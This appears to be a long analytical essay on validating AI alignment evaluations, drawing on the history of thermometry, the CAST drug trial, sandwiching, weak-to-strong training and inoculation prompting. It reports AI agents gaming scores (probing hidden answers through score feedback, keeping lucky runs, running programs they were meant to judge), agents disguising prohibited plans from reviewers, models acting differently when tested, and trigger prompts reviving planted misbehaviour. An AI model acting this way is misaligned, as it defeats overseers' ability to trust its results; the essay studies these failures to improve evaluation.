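The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes how scientists improved the thermometer over a long period. Early makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water freezing and boiling, but they had no trustworthy thermometer to show that these temperatures were fixed. They began with touch and crude instruments, which were good enough to suggest that boiling water was always about equally hot. Better instruments then showed that its temperature varied with air pressure and the vessel, so makers came to prefer the steam above the water, at a standard pressure, as a steadier fixed point.

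Two fixed points still leave everything between them undecided. Suppose makers mark 0 and 100 on three thermometers and divide the space between into equal degrees. A table from Chang's book, reproduced in NYU lecture notes, shows how far apart their readings can be:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which thermometer is right, scientists would need to know which liquid expands evenly as temperature rises, but measuring that requires a thermometer they already know to be correct. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement because it involves a law connecting the quantity we want (temperature) to the one we can see (the height of a liquid).

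In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the law by which their fluids expand. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that such agreement is a minimum requirement for measuring temperature, because one situation cannot have several temperatures. The agreement wasn't proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that it was good enough. He also hadn't shown that air expands evenly, and his tests went only to about 340°C, according to NYU notes on a later chapter.

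Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature using the theory of heat, without reference to any particular substance. To apply his definition, he and James Joule had to take measurements with ordinary, imperfect thermometers. They then used the results to correct the air thermometer.

In what Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, scientists start from an imperfect standard, use its results to build a better one, and repeat, without needing an outside authority. He claims that knowledge can progress this way as measurements become more precise, cover a wider range and become more coherent, but not that coherent measurements must be true. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* describe him as treating coherence as a philosophy "of progress, rather than justification".

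The measurement of very high temperatures shows why he is cautious. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to the NYU notes, his critics' methods were as poorly established as his own, and the main strength of those methods was that their results agreed. Wedgwood's temperatures turned out to be much too high, but if the critics' methods had shared an error, their agreement would have misled everyone.

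### The same steps in an alignment evaluation

For a test of honesty, a fixed point is a case where developers know the truth and also know that the model knows it. Sharma and colleagues came close with their misattributed poems, where the assistants' mistakes were not due to ignorance. Such cases can show whether a judge recognises a plain falsehood, but not how it should score a true answer that leaves out something the user needed to know. Developers who have checked judges only against clear cases should therefore expect that they may disagree about incomplete answers. Two judges could give 0 to every lie and 100 to every full answer, yet score the same incomplete answer 75 and 57, much as the mercury and water thermometers agree at the fixed points but differ between them.

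A model organism, a model with a planted fault, serves as the injected signal. Collins's objection is stronger against model organisms than it was against Weber's critics, because developers may have no confirmed natural example of the fault that worries them most. If someone objects that real lies would be better hidden than the planted ones, developers can follow Drever's example by planting better-hidden lies and repeating the test. They can also use LIGO's method and include the faulty model among ordinary ones without telling the auditors.

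Developers can easily apply Regnault's test by rewording the questions, changing the order of the answers or altering the judge's instructions, none of which should affect how honest the successor is. If the successor's score drops from 92% to 71%, the evaluation is partly measuring something other than honesty. A stable score is weaker evidence that the evaluation measures honesty. InstructGPT's new raters, for example, largely agreed with the original ones but could have shared their biases. The argument from different microscopes works only if the instruments would go wrong in different ways. An AI judge that reads answers and a detector that reads internal activity are less likely to make the same errors than two AI judges trained on much the same text.

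One of Franklin's strategies, checking a result against an established theory, is mostly unavailable here. Physicists could doubt Weber's results because general relativity predicted far fewer gravitational waves than Weber reported. No comparable theory predicts how often a given training method will produce a dishonest model, so an unexpectedly good test score doesn't stand out as Weber's rate did.

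### What an evaluation is valid for

Psychologists have long had to defend tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They use *validity* to mean how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and distinguishes a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, from a *construct*, which cannot. For example, the share of 500 questions that a successor answers falsely is a criterion, and its honesty is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what the developers measured, the more evidence it needs, so a test that cannot support "this model is honest" may still support "this model rarely repeats a user's mistakes about poetry".

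Salaudeen and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for validity, two of which are particularly useful here. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing. Discriminant validity means that it separates things that should be distinct, such as honesty and hesitant wording. A judge that rewards hesitant wording could agree with other judges that do the same and still lack discriminant validity. The researchers also describe validation as a process with no final checklist, which is close to Chang's view of thermometry.

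*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) prioritizes prediction, because the purpose of testing a system is to learn how it will behave after deployment. A test that measures something well in one setting can fail in another. We would learn little about a dog from an intelligence test designed for people, since the dog cannot read the questions. Burden warns that flawed evaluations can create undue confidence in methods for aligning AI.

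### Where the comparison breaks down

*Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2023) describes how measurements in social science become unreliable because people often behave differently when they know that someone is studying them. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which weakens Regnault's method in particular. Ten versions of an honesty test may agree perfectly because the successor recognised all ten. LIGO had to keep its injections secret only from the scientists, since gravitational waves don't change when someone builds a detector, but developers also need to keep a test secret from the model they are testing.

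Training creates a further difficulty because developers adjust models until a judge gives high scores, whereas nobody adjusts water until a thermometer gives the desired reading. The nearest equivalent in physics is choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. Critics accused Weber of choosing his thresholds this way, and Garwin and Levine showed in a computer simulation that doing so could produce an apparent signal from random noise.

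Physicists have a partial remedy, which is to demand stronger evidence when they run more tests. In the 1960s, particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps on graphs, and usually accepted a bump if chance would produce it in a given place no more than 0.27% of the time. They plotted so many graphs each year that false discoveries became likely, so they tightened the standard to 0.0064%. Developers who try many training methods need similar caution. Suppose none of the proposer's forty variants works, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 87%. A stricter threshold or fresh questions would make lucky passes less likely, but neither would help if training had taught the successor to exploit a weakness in the judge, because the successor would exploit it on fresh questions too.

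Iteration also requires that people can notice their mistakes and recover from them. Weber's mistake took up several years of other physicists' time, but it started a field of research, and later researchers thanked him for it. Thermometer makers could make many bad thermometers and keep improving them, because the way water boils didn't change in the meantime. Developers can learn in the same way from a model that flatters its users, provided they recheck their tests on each new generation of models. But they may not get a second attempt with a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

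## Before training: judging the method by its explanation

A proposer that recommends a training method can also explain why it should work. Developers can study the explanation before they train or test a successor. This check depends on their judgment, though, and they may accept an explanation that is wrong.

### Judging a result by how it came about

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating a piece of work, such as a string theory textbook. In *output-focused* evaluation, you read the book and try to follow the physics. In *process-focused* evaluation, you ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements mix the two. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities count as evidence only if Bob could not have invented such a good story, and a superintelligent Bob could have.

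Developers can evaluate a successor by testing its outputs or by examining the process that trained it. They most need evidence about the process where their tests are weakest. They cannot observe what a successor does when the stakes are high and nobody can check, but they can ask whether anything in its training would have taught it to be honest in those situations.

Someone still has to evaluate the explanation. Carlsmith considers research that improves a number the easiest kind to judge, and ordinary science the next easiest. He thinks people are worst at judging what he calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think and argue. He sorts research by how people can check it, regardless of how abstract it is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith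 doesn't count it as conceptual research.

An explanation of a training method usually starts as an argument that reviewers can assess only by reasoning about it. They can then test it like any other scientific claim by working out what it predicts and running small experiments.

### From an explanation to predictions

Reviewers can begin by writing down each causal step. For the honesty method, in which a second model picks the more honest of two answers, the steps are roughly these:

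1. The judge can tell which answer is more honest.
2. The two answers differ in honesty often enough for its choices to be informative.
3. Training teaches the successor honesty, and not some other feature of the chosen answers.
4. The successor stays honest in situations unlike the training questions, including those where it could gain from lying.

Developers can check the first two steps on questions with known answers. They care most about the fourth step, but the proposer may have given no reason to believe it.

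Next, reviewers need a rival explanation and a case where it predicts something different. Suppose the rival is that the successor only learns to sound hesitant. Both explanations predict higher scores from a judge that favors hesitant answers, so a high score is weak evidence for either over the other. Their predictions differ on easy questions, which an honest model should answer plainly. Suppose reviewers start with 50% confidence in the proposer's explanation. If a result has a 90% chance under that explanation and an 80% chance under the rival, seeing it raises their confidence to only 53%. If the result has a 10% chance under the rival, their confidence rises to 90%.

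In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. Readers can practise on the explanations the agents wrote. One proposal used conversations in which a user challenges the model's first answer. The agent argued that models give in because earlier training rewarded agreement, and that imitating good examples does not make giving in less likely. It therefore proposed raising the probability of replies that keep the original answer and lowering the probability of replies that concede.

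The model might instead learn never to change its mind. The abridged proposal printed in the study includes no step to check that the first answer is correct. Whether the model learns to follow the evidence or just to be stubborn, it will resist a user who is wrong, but only a model that follows the evidence should concede when the user is right. Reviewers can design a test of this from the description alone.

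Another agent dealt with a similar problem itself. Its method, the best one found for deception, taught a model to correct false statements planted in a prompt. A model trained only on false statements might learn to contradict everything, so the agent ruled out that explanation by adding matching examples with true statements. But the planted statements came from lists of only 50 facts, such as capitals and currencies. A reviewer could test the model on facts outside the lists to check whether it had learned more than those 50.

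### Checking the code against the description

An explanation helps in judging a training method only if the code does what the explanation describes. In the August 2026 study, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" before training, explaining why the failure occurs and why the method should fix it. The mini-paper also had to give the exact training objective, the source of the data and at least five related works. The system then froze the text so the agent could not invent a better justification after seeing the result.

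One AI monitor read the code to check that the method used no test data and did not copy answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the proposal if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to repeat the training. If the agent edited the code after approval, the monitors had to approve it again before the method could receive a score.

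This procedure ensures that reviewers discuss the method that actually ran, at least where the monitors are reliable. The agents and the monitor enforcing the data rules were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they could share blind spots. The mini-papers also committed the agents to very little. The rules required them to explain why the method should work but barred them from claiming an outcome in the abstract, and a vague expectation of improvement is hard to refute. Developers could add a section where the proposer must name a result that would count against its explanation.

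### Removing the supposedly active part

If one part of a method is supposed to cause the improvement, the improvement should shrink without it. Researchers test this by removing or replacing that part, which they call an *ablation*. In the honesty example, developers could replace the judge's choices with random ones and train again. If the resulting model does just as well, the judge's choices did not cause the improvement. Developers can run this test on a small model before training the real successor.

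Chen and colleagues used a version of this test to ask whether the training objective or the training data mattered more for sycophancy. They restricted what the agents could propose, rather than removing parts from one finished method, and let the agents search again. The agents tried at least 150 methods under each restriction.

The two most restricted groups of agents could only train the model to imitate example answers. One had to use public datasets, while the other could use any data, including text it generated with the model itself. A third group could also train the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the copy might get a question without the user's opinion while the model being trained gets the same question with the opinion. The last group could use any training technique.

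The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.55 closes 25% of its gap, because it gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60. The table shows the combined score of the best method from each search and its results on two of the sycophancy tests. One test concerns feedback on a user's work, and the other uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

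| What the agents could use | Combined score | Feedback | Personal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Imitation and matching a frozen copy, any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any technique, any data | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Letting the agents choose their data freely did not help while they could only use imitation. Adding one new objective raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7%, about two thirds of the way to the unrestricted result. It would therefore have been wrong to attribute the improvement to well-chosen examples, at least for this model.

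The combined score is a geometric mean, which stays low if any one test barely improves, so it makes the difference look larger than it is on some tests. On the feedback test, imitation with free data achieved more than half of the unrestricted improvement. The experiment also covered only one failure in one small model, with a single run for each restriction. In a related experiment on the same model, repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than the differences between set-ups, which reached 12 points. The increase from 18.7% to 26.4% could therefore be due to chance, and even the larger increase from 4.5% needs to be checked with repeated runs.

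Ablations also rely on the tests that are in doubt. If a judge mistakes hesitation for honesty, removing the part of the method that teaches hesitation will lower the score, and that part will look like the source of honesty. An ablation can identify which part of the method raises the score, but developers need other evidence that the score measures what they want.

### Inoculation prompting: an explanation tested by its predictions

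Training data can teach a model something useful together with a fault. *Inoculation prompting* is a method for keeping only the useful part. Developers add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the fault, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Humans devised this method and tested its explanation unusually thoroughly.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. The researchers' explanation was that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

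A simpler explanation is that any difference between the training prompt and the later prompt would have the same effect. If so, irrelevant instructions should work too. Tan and colleagues tested this by training models to write insecure code, which can make them misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. An instruction stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented most of this misbehaviour, but a very similar instruction that mentioned code and not errors did not.

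Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with programs that cheat by passing only the test case they are given. Instructions that asked for cheating protected the model much better than unrelated ones, such as a request not to use a particular programming language.

The explanation also implies that instructions that bring out the fault more strongly before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues measured both effects for many instructions and found correlations of 0.57 for cheating on programming tasks and for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. At a correlation of 0.57, how strongly an instruction brings out the fault accounts for only about a third of the variation in protection.

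The prediction failed in a fifth case, which used the same programming tasks with another model. None of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. The researchers think this model did not follow the instructions because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. That would explain why it didn't cheat, but it remains unclear why the instructions reduced cheating after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports prompts that often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

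Tan and colleagues' cleverest test used associations they had created themselves. They taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of the names as the instruction. If the explanation is right, "You are Bob" should protect against learning Spanish, although the words have nothing to do with Spanish. It did so about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish. "You are Alice" also protected against learning capitals, but less strongly.

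These experiments support the idea that the instruction's meaning matters during training, but they do not show that the fault is gone. Tan and colleagues had found that some prompts could still bring it back, and suggested that the model might have learned to show it only in certain contexts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed this concern in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models behaved well on the standard questions when given no instruction, but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not have this effect on the original model.

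In another experiment, the training data led models to claim to be Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name in a particular format. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, most models almost never did so in ordinary use. Supplying the same instruction again raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the behaviour back. A different training instruction worked much better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect.

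*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a later version that uses an invented word as the marker. Including the word in a prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts that negated the instruction often still produced misbehaviour. Results varied widely between training runs. The instruction's meaning seems to matter during training, but afterwards a prompt that only superficially resembles the instruction can be enough to trigger the misbehaviour.

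The explanation was therefore largely right but incomplete. It was still useful because it suggested looking for the remaining fault in prompts that resemble the training instruction. Someone who knew only that the method passed the standard tests would have had no reason to try those prompts.

### Explanations that persuade, and explanations nobody can follow

If developers reward a proposer for convincing explanations, it may learn to persuade them whether or not it is right, much as preference feedback can teach a model to flatter its users. Some agents in the August 2026 study tried to mislead reviewers without any such training. Among 1,601 proposed methods, Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating, and in eight of these the agent tried to disguise a prohibited plan. One agent intended to defend material modelled on a sycophancy test as "a generic pressure pattern". The evidence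 came from the agents' working notes and reasoning, which a reviewer reading only the finished mini-paper would not have seen.

Asking for predictions gives some protection, because persuasive writing cannot change the result of an experiment. But the reviewers, or a separate AI instructed to find the best rival explanation, should choose the experiments instead of the proposer, which could select predictions that would also hold under every plausible rival explanation.

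An honest explanation may also be too difficult for its reviewers to understand. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AIs debate it. Human experts could be in the same position if an AI's research went far beyond theirs. They could still check whether the AI's predictions came true, but they would struggle to think of a rival explanation that made the same predictions.

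Developers can delay this problem by asking for simpler methods. In the August 2026 study, another Claude model rated the complexity of the proposals, which rose over the course of every search. Later proposals also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a search, complexity was much more weakly correlated with the score, sometimes negatively. Developers may therefore lose little by asking the proposer to remove parts until the effect starts to disappear, which would leave fewer causal steps to check.

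### A heart drug that did what doctors expected

In a well-known case from medicine, a plausible explanation led to deaths. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives and prescribed them before anyone had run a large trial that counted deaths.

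The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. Its investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The first causal step therefore held for every patient in the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's 1989 preliminary report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

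The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they probably also made damaged hearts more prone to fatal rhythms. Reviewers who checked only the proposed mechanism would have found good evidence for it but missed the more important one. A training method could also have opposing effects. In Dubiński and colleagues' persona experiment, the instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour in ordinary use but made it almost certain when the instruction appeared again.

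The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence that some mechanism connects them. Without evidence of a mechanism, a correlation may be due to chance or a hidden common cause. Researchers who know a mechanism still need to measure the outcome, because another mechanism may cancel or reverse the expected effect, as in CAST.

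Critics point out that doctors have often known that a treatment worked long before they knew how. People took aspirin for pain for more than seventy years before John Vane explained its action in 1971. Defenders reply that researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists but don't need to know its details, and that good trials can provide part of this evidence.

The case for wanting both kinds of evidence is stronger for alignment than for most drugs. The CAST investigators could count deaths, but developers cannot safely wait to count a successor's serious harms. They have to extrapolate from less dangerous situations, so they need some reason to think that what they observed there will hold in more dangerous ones.

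### Beyond the cases tested

A tested explanation can give developers a reason to expect a method to work beyond the cases they tested. Suppose two methods produce equally honest successors on the same 500 questions. For the first, the developers know only the score. For the second, they have also confirmed several predictions that follow from its explanation but not from rival ones, and they know which conditions the method depends on. They have more reason to expect the second method to work on a larger model or a new kind of question, provided those conditions still hold.

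Developers using inoculation prompting on a new model, for instance, can first check whether the model connects the instruction with the fault. If it doesn't, good results on the old model are weaker evidence that the method will work on the new one. Developers can also test the new model on prompts that resemble the training instruction before they rely on its ordinary behaviour.

How far developers can extrapolate depends on which steps of the explanation they have tested. If a method reduces lies about capitals and currencies, and tests confirm the account of how it does so, developers may be justified in using it for other factual questions. Those results are weak evidence about lies that would help the model avoid correction, unless the same account covers them too. A method with no good explanation may still deserve a small trial, since some useful methods will work before anyone understands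 them. The same trial is needed even when the explanation is excellent, because the drugs tested in CAST also had an excellent explanation and still increased deaths.

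## First trials: settings where the right answer is known

Developers can first try the method on a small problem with known answers, so that scoring the result doesn't depend on a judge that may be unreliable. They keep the answers out of training and use them only to score the finished model. For the honesty method, they could look up the correct answers to a set of questions, have the judge choose between pairs of responses without seeing them, and train a small successor on the judge's choices. If the successor has only learned to sound hesitant, they will find that it makes as many false statements as before.

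The developers don't have to trust the judge in these trials, because the answer key doesn't come from the judge. But they want to use the method where no answer key exists, so they still need a reason to think the small problem resembles the real one.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a trial of this kind called *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, which was trained on far more medical text than most people have read but tended to write like a random internet user. People with less medical expertise than the model try to get good advice from it without help from doctors, and doctors then judge the advice. The first group is in the position everyone will be in when models surpass every expert, except that in the trial doctors can still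 check the advice.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep working until they are convinced that the model performs well. In the outer loop, experts check whether it does, and researchers revise the oversight technique and try again. The goal is a technique that works on the first attempt, because one day nobody will be able to run the outer loop.

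Their own experiment was simpler, and they did not train the model. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a 5,000-word story they could consult for only five minutes.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
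| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and model together did better than either alone, although the model often made mistakes. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Detecting this overconfidence required the answer key. The experiment was easier than a real case in one respect: participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group of five for doing so well alone that the model could add little.

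One commenter on Cotra's essay thought that people had been failing at sandwiching for centuries. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, but doesn't know the law, has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter expected the two of them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert would.

### Weak-to-strong training

Experiments with people are slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-experts with a small AI model, in an experiment with three steps:

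1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to some task. Then have it label new examples, making whatever mistakes it makes.
2. Train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The student might copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. But if it has already learned how to do the task from training on large amounts of text, the labels only need to indicate which task to do, and the student may then do it better than the teacher can.

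*Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, measures how far it gets:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{trained score}-\text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak score}}$$

The trained score is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy that learned from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75%, and the copy 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. PGR can mislead when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the copy had reached only 64%, a lucky gain of two points would have given a PGR of 0.5.

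Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confidence in its own answers, even where they differed from the teacher's. On the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. EleutherAI, a research group, tested several modifications in its own experiments and found possible signs of a consistent benefit only from the added confidence.

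Even an occasional look at the key can inflate the result. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student scored highest against the key raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. They also consulted the key many times while developing their methods, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that work.

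### Nine AI agents look for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents proposed the training methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the weak-to-strong problem with little guidance. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

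The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The training examples came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined further examples from these datasets with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues reserved two more tasks, checking maths solutions and checking computer programs, to see whether the methods would work on other tasks.

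Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Each agent then worked in its own isolated environment, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

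The comparison favored the agents, who could invent new methods and had far more working hours, while the two people adapted existing methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison". Still, the agents closed almost the whole gap, whereas earlier methods had closed less than a quarter of it.

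The agents did better when each started from a different, loosely described idea, such as reweighting the data. Without these starting points, they soon converged on a few similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied partly on consistency. If a model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, it should also give A 80% when A comes second. The method trained the student to be both confident and consistent, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. Regnault used this kind of agreement to test thermometers. But developers can't use consistency as an independent check once a method trains for it. A student could also be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it always preferred the longer reply.

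Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, was designed to identify the teacher's errors. It compared the teacher's labels with the preferences the strong model had before training, estimated how reliable the teacher was on each kind of example, and corrected the labels. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and used the student's predictions to correct them again.

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the best methods to the maths and programming tasks. They could retune the methods' numerical settings but not add or remove parts. The top method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on programming. This second method depended heavily on what the strong model could judge before any training, and the model was much worse at judging programs than maths.

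### Higher scores without better methods

The agents also found several ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- They used accidental patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a maths problem usually being correct.
- They trained with many random starting values, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next one.
- They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing their predictions and watching how the score moved.
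- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked.

Nobody on the team had predicted these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting an agent's score requests helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used such shortcuts.

Researchers usually look for shortcuts with an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses examples unlike the training data. For maths, Wen and colleagues used problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, and for programming they used problems harder than those in training. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed these tests. If the most common answer is usually right for both ordinary and competition problems, testing on competition problems will not expose a method that relies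 on choosing that answer. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. Those datasets would also need to lack the pattern the method exploits, which is hard to ensure if nobody knows what it is.

The shortcuts limit what we can conclude from the figure of 0.97. The agents could request unlimited scores on the chat test and keep whatever worked, so the test was not held out. The results of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming are better evidence that the top method does something useful, because the agents developed it on a different task.

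### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a trial of the agents' most effective method. According to the technical report, however, the trial used the label-correcting method, whose PGR was 0.78. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the top method would have done.

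Wen and colleagues think they may have failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge. The method needs the model's preferences from before training, which they measured by making it choose "A" or "B" immediately. These preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason before choosing might have given a stronger signal, but they did not try it.

The method worked on the models and data where the agents found it but stopped working when both changed. The Decoder stresses that the effect vanished in production. Wen and colleagues partly accept this criticism, since they found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

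These readings are compatible. The label-correcting method works only if the strong model already has useful preferences, and one of the methods tested on programming had failed for a similar reason. A reviewer who had written down that condition could have measured the larger model's preferences and expected trouble before the training began. One trial of one method cannot decide between the two readings. If a better way of asking the model restores the benefit, that would support Wen and colleagues' reading. If the preferences become clear and the benefit still doesn't appear, the sceptic is probably right.

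Some preferences may be impossible to draw out this way. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that used only the model's existing knowledge did no better than guessing, because the model could not have worked out this rule from what it knew about good poetry. Preferences specific to a developer or its raters could cause the same problem.

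No independent replication of the April result seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shares two authors with the April one and addressed a different problem. It added benchmarks hidden from the agents and a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the scores in that trial came from an AI auditor rather than an answer key.

### When a small problem resembles the real one

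A training method that works on a small problem should work on a real one if the conditions it depends on are the same. The three conditions most likely to differ are what causes the supervisor's mistakes, how far the model's ability exceeds the supervisor's, and whether the model has any reason to mislead.

**The supervisor's mistakes.** Suppose two teachers each mislabel 30% of the examples. The first makes mistakes with no clear pattern, so its student can still learn the correct rule, which is the only pattern in the labels. The second is wrong whenever the false answer agrees with the user, and its student can learn this exception as well. Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students surpassed their teachers by more when the teachers' mistakes were hard to imitate. They also found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones.

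That second finding may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so they may become very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. They get no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. A student model could therefore reproduce human errors as easily as it ignores GPT-2's. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results are similar.

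A teacher can also make different mistakes on different data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when the test data differed from the training data, weak supervision became much less effective and sometimes left the student worse than its teacher. Results improved when the student had several teachers and learned how much weight to give each one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that research in this area has generally assumed clean data, although in practice teachers and data often share systematic biases.

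**The gap in ability.** In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, students recovered more than 40% of the performance gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker, and almost none with the smallest teachers. Training through a series of intermediate-sized models helped in chess but not in predicting people's preferences. Developers can repeat a trial with wider gaps in ability between teacher and student to see whether the result declines. The April experiment's main result covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show how results change as the gap widens.

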